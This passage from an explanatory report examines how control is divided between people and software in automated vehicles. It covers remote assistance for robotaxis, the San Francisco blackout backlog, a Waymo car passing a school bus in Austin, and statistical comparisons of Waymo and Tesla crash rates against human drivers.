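Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter such a fault within about four seconds. Investigators for a US House of Representatives committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. As with takeover times in cars, the design relied on a quick response and had too little protection if the pilot took longer.

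Boeing's corrected software compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the aircraft climbs too steeply, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column. Like the 50-newton limit on steering in Regulation 171, this last change lets a person overpower the software without understanding the fault.

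## Remote help for cars with no driver

A passenger in the back of a robotaxi can't override its software, and often nobody is on board. If the software gets stuck, help has to come over a mobile network from someone who may be thousands of miles away. Most public information about this remote help comes from letters that seven American companies sent in February and March 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating it.

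### What triggers a request and who may refuse

The car's software sends a request for remote help when it detects something it can't resolve or has low confidence about. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, gives an unusual road closure as an example. Waymo's cars also send requests when they could continue with high confidence but more context might help. Some requests have nothing to do with driving, such as checks on whether the car is empty or clean.

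At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, remote staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can also see the car's planned next move. Motional's staff see only the outside of the car. They might answer a factual question, approve the software's proposed plan, or suggest a different path. In an example from Motional's letter, a car stops at a blocked pick-up area, and remote staff suggest making two lane changes in a row instead of waiting for the traffic to clear.

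The car doesn't have to follow the suggestion. All seven companies told Markey that their software checks advice against what the sensors detect and rejects anything dangerous. In a Waymo example, a cyclist was about to cross the suggested path, so the car waited until the road was clear before setting off.

Waymo's agents wait in a pool, answer a question in seconds and return to the pool. They don't watch the cars between requests, so remote help, like a takeover request, is no use against a hazard that the software doesn't recognise.

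### How delay affects remote assistance and remote driving

A slow connection is more dangerous in remote driving than in remote assistance, because every delay adds to the time the car takes to steer or brake. This table combines the letters with *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the letters and follow-up questions.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | Can they drive the car? |
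|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) | No, apart from a 2 mph tool |
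| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 ms | No |

Suppose someone drives a car remotely at 100 km/h with a delay of 250 milliseconds each way. The picture takes a quarter of a second to arrive and the command takes another quarter to return. In that half-second the car travels

27.8 m/s × 0.5 s ≈ 14 metres

If a remote driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 56 metres before it starts to brake, compared with 42 metres if the driver were on board. At 10 mph, the half-second delay adds only 2.2 metres, so Tesla's speed limit is sensible, though the company hasn't published its delay. Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a stranded car, and its staff can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped. Waymo's tool lets an agent nudge a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

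In remote assistance, the agent's thinking time matters far more than network delay. At the closed ramp, a driverless car that slowed to 50 km/h while it waited would still be about 100 metres from the cones when an agent answered after ten seconds. Using an agent in the Philippines instead of Arizona would add a fifth of a second to the round trip, and the car would travel less than three metres in that time.

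Markey's office argues that Waymo's longer overseas delay is a safety risk, citing research in which a 300-millisecond delay made remote driving dangerous, but Waymo's overseas agents don't drive the cars. The office's other objection, that these agents need only a Philippine driving licence, is more serious because they may have to interpret American road signs. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules and that only staff in the United States handle the most complex emergencies.

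### What the companies have not disclosed

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. Two weeks after giving Senator Markey these figures, the company declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors its ratio of agents to cars, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. The fleet has since grown to 4,488 cars.

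None of the seven companies would say how often its cars need help. The published figures put only a loose upper limit on Waymo's rate. Each week, seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work and the cars drive about 4 million miles, or 340 miles per agent-hour. An agent who took 30 seconds over each request and never paused could answer 120 an hour. That limits the rate to one request for every 2.8 miles of driving, though the true rate could be a thousand times lower.

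Waymo argues in its letter that the number of requests isn't a useful measure of the software's performance, partly because the cars resolve the vast majority of them before an agent replies. This is a fair objection to publishing one total, which would count a cleanliness check the same as a blocked road. But it doesn't explain why Waymo couldn't publish the number of answers that changed what a car did. Markey also requested that figure, which Waymo regards as a trade secret.

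Motional disclosed slightly more. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. It attributes the drop to better software for changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. But without the total number of interactions, we can't tell how much of the drop came from fewer interactions about obstacles and how much from more of other kinds.

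### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark on many main roads. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also send a request for a remote agent to confirm that they can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the outage caused a spike in requests and a backlog.

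Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal. Cars that needed confirmation waited at junctions until an agent answered, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

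Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Some accounts, including SFCTA's, mistake stops for cars and describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The 1,593 stops also include waits in ordinary traffic, so the total overstates how often the cars themselves were the problem. But a stop that blocked a junction for an hour counts the same as a two-minute pause, and Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

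At least three of the cars hindered emergency services. SFCTA reports that they delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo's lawyer refused to say how many of its cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). The company disclosed the number three weeks later.

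Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The two are hard to separate here. When its service was much smaller, Waymo programmed the cars to wait for confirmation, and it kept that rule as the fleet grew. The rule was cautious for each car, but it made hundreds of cars depend on the same group of people at once.

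### Why the queue grew so quickly

Suppose ten agents look after 200 cars and spend 30 seconds on each request. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day each car sends a request every 20 minutes, so about 10 a minute come in from the whole fleet. The agents are busy half the time, and a car rarely has to wait.

Then the power fails, and each car now needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. If answers came at once, the cars would send about 40 requests a minute, twice what the team can handle. The backlog grows until so many cars are waiting that those still moving send only 20 requests a minute. At that point

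cars = answers per minute × (minutes driving + minutes waiting)

200 = 20 × (5 + W)

W = 5 minutes

Each car drives for five minutes and then stands still for five, so at any moment half the fleet is stationary, much of it at junctions.

Such an outage barely shows up in average demand. If it lasts one hour a month, the average rises from 10 requests a minute to about 10.04. A team sized for the average could cope if the cars met hazards independently, because 200 cars would then rarely get stuck in the same few minutes. But a power cut, flood or earthquake gives many of them the same problem at once.

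In this example, doubling the team would nearly eliminate the wait, but the extra agents would have little to do for the rest of the month. Halving the requests would help about as much, and Waymo mainly chose to reduce requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests about dark signals, and an alert warns staff when such requests suddenly increase. These changes should help in the next power cut, but they would do less in an emergency where the requests were about something else, such as rubble in the road.

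The order in which remote staff answer requests for help also matters. In a simple queue, a car blocking a fire engine waits as long as an empty car on a quiet street. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. Waymo has since told the city that it now prioritises operational problems by urgency.

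Smith also asks what would have happened if the mobile networks had failed. The companies say a car that loses its connection can stop safely by itself, but a street may not have room for dozens of cars to pull over. Koopman says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. This seems reasonable, since a big earthquake could cut the power, damage roads and overload the phone networks at once.

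### What passengers can do

A Waymo passenger can press a button to ask the car to pull over, but the software chooses where to stop. European Union rules for fully automated vehicles require a way for passengers to request a stop. Waymo passengers can also call support staff from the car's screen or the app, and California requires driverless cars to have a two-way link for such calls.

If the car can't continue, Waymo tells passengers to stay seated with their belts on, but they may get out if they think that is wiser. One passenger escaped through a window after a Waymo car drove into floodwater, according to a CNN investigation summarised in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026). None of these controls lets a passenger steer around a hazard.

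Waymo has asked the police to check on passengers who didn't get out at the end of a ride, and some turned out to be drunk and asleep. The company told CNN it had cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than half.

### What police and firefighters can do

Firefighters blocked by a robotaxi can call the company and ask remote staff to move it. During the power cut, one San Francisco dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports from a city hearing. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline in all, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. San Francisco's mayor eventually got the cars off the road by phoning Waymo's chief executive, an option fire crews don't have.

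Since 1 July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has required companies to let emergency crews reach a human within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a device that lets crews standing beside it talk to remote staff. When officials declare an emergency zone, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The power to declare these zones may be the most useful, because it can keep robotaxis away before anyone has to move them.

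A prompt answer doesn't guarantee that the car will move. Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department told the hearing that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled car, so crews have to do it themselves. In the power cut, emergency workers switched two Waymo cars out of automated mode and moved them by hand. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved about 60 more. Moving a car by hand is the closest anyone outside the company can get to an override, but it takes a trained person away from an emergency.

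Waymo cars continued to block traffic in 2026, even without a power cut. On 1 March, one blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. In a video posted in May, a driver sat behind two Waymo cars at a traffic light through ten green phases. She called 911 after about 50 minutes, according to Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*. Waymo may have had a good reason for each car's caution, but the cars still blocked the people behind them, and the only remedy this driver found was calling the police.

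### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, just before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so.

The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the agent answered, and nobody was hurt.

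The NTSB hasn't yet explained the agent's mistake. Markey's office says a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence may have contributed. The second is unlikely because the agent was in Michigan, and Waymo described only its overseas staff as holding foreign licences. Other drivers may have misled the agent, since a stream of cars passing a bus makes it look as though the bus isn't loading, but this is speculation.

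The case also shows a gap in the companies' assurance that cars reject dangerous advice. When an agent suggests a path, the software can check it for obstacles. In Austin, the agent instead told the software that the bus wasn't loading, and the path past the bus was physically clear. The danger was that a child might step out, but once the software had accepted the agent's answer, it had no basis for keeping the car stopped.

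A better design would give the answer some weight without treating it as certain. Suppose the software is 90% sure that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the odds that the signals are active are

(0.90 / 0.10) × (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.09

The probability is about 8%, or one in twelve. That is far too high to justify passing a bus that may be loading children when waiting would take perhaps a minute. The car should wait or ask a second agent, though two people watching the same video may make the same mistake. Getting a second opinion on every question would also double the team's work during a power cut.

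### Advice that works as permission

The companies describe remote staff as a source of information. That is accurate for steering and braking, apart from Tesla's low-speed exception. But in Austin the car waited until a person answered, and many cars in San Francisco did the same. When a car won't move without an answer, the person answering has authority over whether it moves, even if the software still controls how it moves.

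Smith says a car is arguably a Level 3 system if it pauses in a live traffic lane until help comes, in a situation where a human driver would not pause. Aurora says its lorries would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answered a request for help. SAE's current definitions allow a minimal risk manoeuvre to end in a traffic lane, so Smith wants a stricter minimum. That would give companies a reason to design cars that can wait somewhere safe.

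Remote staff can also help in ways that software would struggle to match. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, it stopped in its lane. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student had already walked to the kerb with minor injuries, so moving the car didn't carry the danger it had in the Cruise crash. However, Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not an agent confirms the collision, which could repeat Cruise's mistake.

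No US federal standard covers who may give remote advice or how companies must check it. Senator Edward J. Markey plans a bill on the location and qualifications of remote staff, connection delays and reporting, according to his office. The reporting rules would probably matter most. Motional told Markey that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss involving its cars, but Waymo and May Mobility refused to release their records of such events. Without those records, nobody outside the companies can work out how often remote agents give wrong answers or how often cars act on them.

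## What crash records show about each way of dividing control

Crash records are much more informative about driverless cars than about partial automation or Level 3 systems. Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same city streets. Studies of partial automation have found no convincing benefit beyond that of simpler features such as automatic emergency braking. Level 3 cars have driven too few miles for anyone to judge their safety.

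### Waymo's record over 271 million miles

In September 2026 Waymo published crash data for 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through the end of June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The comparison with human drivers covers ordinary streets but not freeways, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The table gives the rates from Waymo's safety page, in crashes per million miles.

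| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These rates imply about 182 injury crashes, compared with 1,023 expected from the benchmark. If the benchmark is right, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the count) runs from a 79% to an 85% reduction. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the rates imply three instead of about 58. Even with so few crashes, the interval runs from an 85% to a 99% reduction.

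The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. This table shows injury crashes over the same distance.

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. A car can do less to prevent being hit from behind than to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead.

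Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal (Kusano et al., 2025). According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), that study covered 56.7 million miles and also found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

### Matching the human benchmark to Waymo's streets

A robotaxi fleet spends much of its time in dense city centres, where people crash more often, so comparing it with a citywide average would be unfair to it. Waymo starts from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. It then weights each small area by how much its own cars drive there:

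benchmark = sum over areas of (share of Waymo's miles × human crash rate)

Suppose human drivers have five injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the right human benchmark for it is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8. If the fleet has two injury crashes per million miles, its rate is about 11% higher than the human average but about 47% lower than the right benchmark.

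Waymo also raises the benchmark for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them go unreported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82%.

The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. That makes it the right comparison for measuring how robotaxis change the number of people hurt on the roads, but it doesn't show whether the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo has a model of such a driver for simulations, but nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so there is no crash rate to compare with.

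### The insurance institute's check

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of IIHS made their own comparison for 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. Companies must report even trivial contacts involving driverless cars, but people rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 977 incidents from all companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They removed about a quarter, mostly because the incident wasn't a crash, wasn't on a public road or happened under manual driving. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the remaining 736.

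Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The agreement is more persuasive because the study did not use Waymo's benchmark or Waymo's judgement of which crashes count, though the mileage data still came from Waymo.

The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 35% lower there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap comes from crash severity, since the IIHS study found a 76% lower rate when it counted only injury crashes. Different benchmarks probably explain much of the rest. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area and found that human drivers had injury crashes about as often around San Francisco as around Phoenix (1.27 and 1.33 per million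 miles). Waymo's weighted benchmarks for the two places are 6.71 and 1.95. Weighting is the better method in principle, because the fleet does most of its driving in the densest districts, but it makes Waymo's San Francisco result depend heavily on accurate weights.

The IIHS study also examined two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes, in which Waymo's cars ran into another vehicle twice, a rate 91% lower than that of human drivers. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 13 times, a rate 40% lower, although the interval for that figure just includes no difference. If Waymo's cars often braked for no good reason, other drivers would probably hit them more often than they hit each other, but the study found no sign of this.

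Nobody was on board in 31 of the 64 crashes, which lowers the injury counts. Jang measured this effect across several companies' driverless cars, using only crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the crashes of human-driven cars. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo's best answer is that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by the same 82% as injury crashes, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

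### What the mileage can show about deaths

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, and the one about which the data say least. Teoh and colleagues counted no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, so at the human rate one would expect

50 million × 4,895 / 222 billion ≈ 1.1

At the human rate, 1.1 deaths would have been expected, so average human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of matching Waymo's record of zero deaths (e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.33). On this evidence alone, Waymo's fatality rate could have been anywhere from near zero to 2.7 times the human rate, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence by the rule of three (3 / 1.1 ≈ 2.7).

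At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, but it had about three crashes with serious injury or death, so between zero and three should have been fatal. The table gives the highest rate compatible with each of these counts, assuming the human rate from the earlier study still applies.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Highest compatible rate, relative to human drivers |
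|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.30 |

With two or three fatal crashes, the mileage would still be too low to show that the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough for a statistical test. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, because much the same crashes cause both, but this is an inference from injury data.

### Partial automation and emergency braking

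Partial automation is harder to study, because owners switch it on and off and police reports rarely record whether it was in use. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, compared cars that had the feature with similar cars that didn't. She used police-reported crashes from 17 states and odometer readings for model year 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs.

Emergency braking clearly reduced rear-end crashes. On freeways, Rogues with emergency braking alone ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as Rogues without it (rate ratio 0.51, interval 0.36 to 0.71). Rogues that also had partial automation did better still. But Cicchino also looked at slow local roads, where drivers seldom use partial automation and its steering mostly doesn't work. The table compares Rogues that had partial automation with those that had only the matching crash-avoidance feature.

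| Crash type | Freeways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |

The cars with partial automation crashed less on both kinds of road, and the difference was if anything larger where the system was mostly off. Something else about these cars or their owners must therefore explain at least part of the difference, which freeway data alone would not have shown. Better headlights are one candidate, because the difference in lane-departure crashes was greatest in the dark. Among the BMWs, partial automation made no significant difference to lane departures (0.89, with an interval of 0.68 to 1.17).

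Insurance claims show the same pattern. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, studied the same models in 2021. On the Rogue, emergency braking cut claims for damage to other people's property by 8%, and partial automation cut them no further. On the BMWs, emergency braking cut these claims by 13%. Adding adaptive cruise control raised the reduction to 25%, probably in part because those cars also had a more capable version of emergency braking. Adding lane centring, which turns cruise control into partial automation, did not reduce claims further. IIHS (2024) concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature.

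These results don't show that partial automation is useless or harmful. The systems were early designs, and some owners hardly used them. The possible benefit is also small. In 2021, only about 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States happened on interstates and were of the kinds such a system might prevent. If drivers used it for half of their interstate miles, it could prevent at most 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking would already have prevented some of those. A benefit or harm of 1% or 2% would be very hard to detect in data like these.

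### Tesla's figures and their comparison groups

Tesla claims a much larger benefit for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which works on city streets as well as freeways. This table combines North American figures from IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) with slightly older ones from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

| Group | Miles per major collision |
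|---|---|
| Tesla using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 5.5 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without those features | 855,000 |
| US average | 660,000 |

The ratio between the first and last rows is about eight, but even with the driving system off, a Tesla with emergency braking and similar features goes 3.3 times as far between crashes as the average American vehicle. That part of the gap reflects newer cars and different owners. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that the average car in the comparison is more than 12 years old, and dismisses Tesla's report as marketing.

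The crash count behind the US average is also questionable. Tesla takes it from a federal survey of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow, which it treats as the closest match to its own category of major collisions. That category consists largely of crashes in which an airbag deployed. A car can need a tow without its airbags deploying, so the comparison probably makes other drivers look worse than they are. Tesla acknowledges that the estimate could be too high or too low.

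*Tesla's FSD ‘32,000 lives saved’ claim challenged by experts* (The News International, 2026) reports that Tesla used its statistical comparisons to help win regulators' approval in the Netherlands. The article summarises a Reuters investigation that found several of the comparisons invalid.

Tesla argues, reasonably, that supervised self-driving is best compared with manual driving in its own cars. *Article 39*, a Tesla submission to European regulators, makes this comparison by road type, using about 1.9 billion miles of supervised driving in North America in 2025. Major collisions were less frequent in supervised driving than in manual driving with active safety features, by 69% on main through roads, 50% on busier urban streets and 40% on minor local ones. The comparison has to account for road type because 63% of the supervised miles were on highways, compared with 46% of the manual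 miles.

The problem with these figures is that drivers choose when to use the system, and Tesla says it couldn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Teslarati reports that an earlier release gave 830 major collisions in 4.39 billion supervised miles. That is enough data to estimate the rate to within about 7%, so chance is a smaller concern.

Suppose that on a certain type of road, 90% of the miles are easy, with 0.2 crashes per million miles, and 10% are difficult, with 2. Manual drivers take the miles as they come, while owners mostly switch the system off for the difficult parts, so that only 2% of its miles are difficult. The rates are

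manual: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.38 per million miles

with the system: 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 2 ≈ 0.24 per million miles

The system appears to cut crashes by 38%, about the same as the reduction Tesla found on minor roads, even though it performs just like a manual driver in each situation. Selection would have to be much stronger to produce the 69% reduction on main roads, so part of that reduction may well be real. Tesla could check by comparing drives on the same stretch of road at the same hour and in the same weather.

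Even a perfect comparison would measure the driver and the system together. Crashes that a supervising driver prevents by overriding the system don't appear in the records, so crash figures can't show either how the system would perform if nobody could override it, or how much the driver contributes.

Critics of Tesla sometimes use federal crash reports just as carelessly. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous analyst Motorhead (2026) counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance from January to September 2026, well over twice as many as a year earlier. But use of the system also grew quickly, and city driving rose from 36% to 42% of its miles between two of Tesla's reports. Because crashes are more frequent in cities, the shift toward city driving would shorten the average distance between crashes even if the system performed as well as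 before on every road.

### Robotaxis with a monitor, and Level 3 cars

Published crash data for Waymo and Tesla robotaxis aren't detailed enough to show what a trained safety monitor adds to good software. Of the 89 crashes involving Waymo's cars that Teoh and colleagues thought people would report, 25 happened outside driverless operation. But Waymo publishes mileage only for driverless trips, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for those 25. Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes between mid-2025 and early 2026, according to Rallies' *Tesla’s FSD Logs 8.2B Miles with 7x Fewer Collisions*, but that count doesn't separate trips with a monitor from trips without one.

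Level 3 cars have even less to go on. The Arcfox fleet in Beijing had covered about 150,000 km, or 93,000 miles, by mid-October 2026. At the rate of the American city drivers in the IIHS study, one would expect

93,000 × 4.06 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.38

police-reported crashes over that distance. Ordinary drivers would have about a two-in-three chance of getting through it without any. The expected number of deaths is about 0.002. Expressways in Beijing differ from streets in Phoenix, but no plausible adjustment would make this distance informative. European manufacturers had Level 3 cars on sale for several years, yet none seems to have published the mileage and crashes that a comparison would need. The case for or against an on-call driver therefore has to come from takeover experiments.

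### What federal crash reports leave out

Most American crash data on automated cars come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automation above Level 1. NHTSA collects the reports mainly to find defects, and they are poorly suited to comparing safety.

The largest omission in crash records is mileage. No national rule requires companies to report how far their cars drive, so outsiders can calculate crash rates only for companies that volunteer the figure. For the rest, outsiders have only raw crash counts, which can make the fleet that drives the most look the most dangerous.

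The reports also contain duplicates, because companies file updates and two firms may report the same crash. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. Companies can black out some or all of the description, and what remains is often vague. Jang used a language model to classify, from the descriptions, which crashes were serious enough to report to the police, then checked the results against other fields on the form. In 46% of the crashes for which the form named a police agency, the model classified the crash as not reportable and the description didn't mention the police.

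Some fields mean different things for different companies. For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who took "None" to mean driverless would find 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024, 455 of them Waymo's, and would miss all of Cruise's driverless crashes. The towing field is also easy to misread. In 791 crashes only the reporting company's car needed a tow, and in 159 the other vehicle did. Operators often tow a car because it can't resume driving by itself, so a tow may be a poor measure of how hard the impact was.

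From June 2025 NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of the most minor property damage, which brings the data closer to police records but makes years harder to compare. The same change removed the crash's postcode from the form, and NHTSA restored it that September, according to Waymo.

NHTSA's crash report form doesn't properly record who was in control, which is its most serious gap for comparing human override with system authority. The form covers crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, but in that time the driver may have grabbed the wheel to avoid a lorry or floored the accelerator by mistake. It also doesn't distinguish a remote worker who steered the car from one who only gave advice. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to record who was in control and what any remote worker did, along with mileage for each mode of operation.

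### Why disengagement counts don't measure safety

For years, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report how often their cars switched from automated to manual driving. News reports used these disengagement counts to rank the companies, on the theory that cars with better software disengage less often.

However, drivers disengage for many reasons. Without filtering, Wang and Zhou's count of takeovers would have been 2.7 times as high, mostly because it would have included drivers who were going somewhere the system couldn't take them. The count also depends on the roads and on what test drivers are told. A company that tells them to take over at the slightest doubt will record more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, but it will probably have fewer crashes.

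A disengagement count also leaves out the most dangerous cases, in which the human should have taken over and didn't. The Ford driver in San Antonio, for example, did not intervene before the impact. A company could therefore lower its count by hiring less attentive drivers.

Still, some takeovers reveal a problem. Wang and Zhou built a model of how people brake behind another vehicle and used it to simulate one second of human driving from the same starting point as the system. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car ahead loomed larger under the system's control than in the simulation. This suggests that people often intervene because the car isn't driving as they would, but it doesn't show that a crash would have followed.

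### Simulating what would have happened

Counterfactual simulation tries to answer that last question. Engineers take the recording of a takeover, remove the human's action at the moment it began, and let the driving software continue in a simulation with the other road users. If the simulated car hits something, the human probably prevented a collision. If the real car crashed and the simulated one doesn't, the human probably caused one. The net value of the overrides is then

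collisions prevented − collisions caused

with some allowance for severity, since preventing a fatal crash is worth causing many scrapes.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020), published by Waymo, covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. It reports 47 collisions and minor contacts, of which 18 happened on the road and 29 happened only in simulations of what the car would have done without the operator. The operators therefore seem to have prevented more contacts than occurred. This is some of the best direct evidence that an attentive human can help, although it concerns trained staff and software that is now very old.

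A count of the collisions that human overrides prevented doesn't show their net effect without a count of the collisions they caused. No company seems to have published the two together. The count of prevented collisions comes from simulation, so it also depends on assumptions about how other people behave. If they don't react to the simulated car, as in AlpaSim, the result exaggerates the operator's contribution.

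Waymo has also simulated the reverse, replacing a human driver with its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but a study of crashes that people had can't include the ones that only software would have, such as one where a car drives between the cones into a construction site.

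### A low average and a repeated failure

Waymo's cars can crash far less often than people and still get the same rare situation wrong again and again. Suppose a car meets a certain hazard once every 100,000 miles, always mishandles it, and injures someone one time in a hundred. This adds

(1 / 100,000) × (1 / 100) = 0.1 injury crashes per million miles

The hazard would raise Waymo's actual rate from 0.67 to 0.77, which is still 80% below the human benchmark, so the change would be hard to notice in the average alone. But a fleet that drives four million miles a week would encounter the hazard 40 times a week and injure someone about every two and a half weeks. Each injury would result from a fault that engineers could identify and might be able to fix.

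Waymo's low average crash rate doesn't excuse the failure, because the company could fix the fault and keep nearly all of the safety benefit. Until it does, it could keep its cars away from the hazard. But at the reported rates, each million miles in a Waymo car instead of an ordinary one means about three fewer injury crashes, and a regulator who took every car off the road over one fault would lose that reduction.

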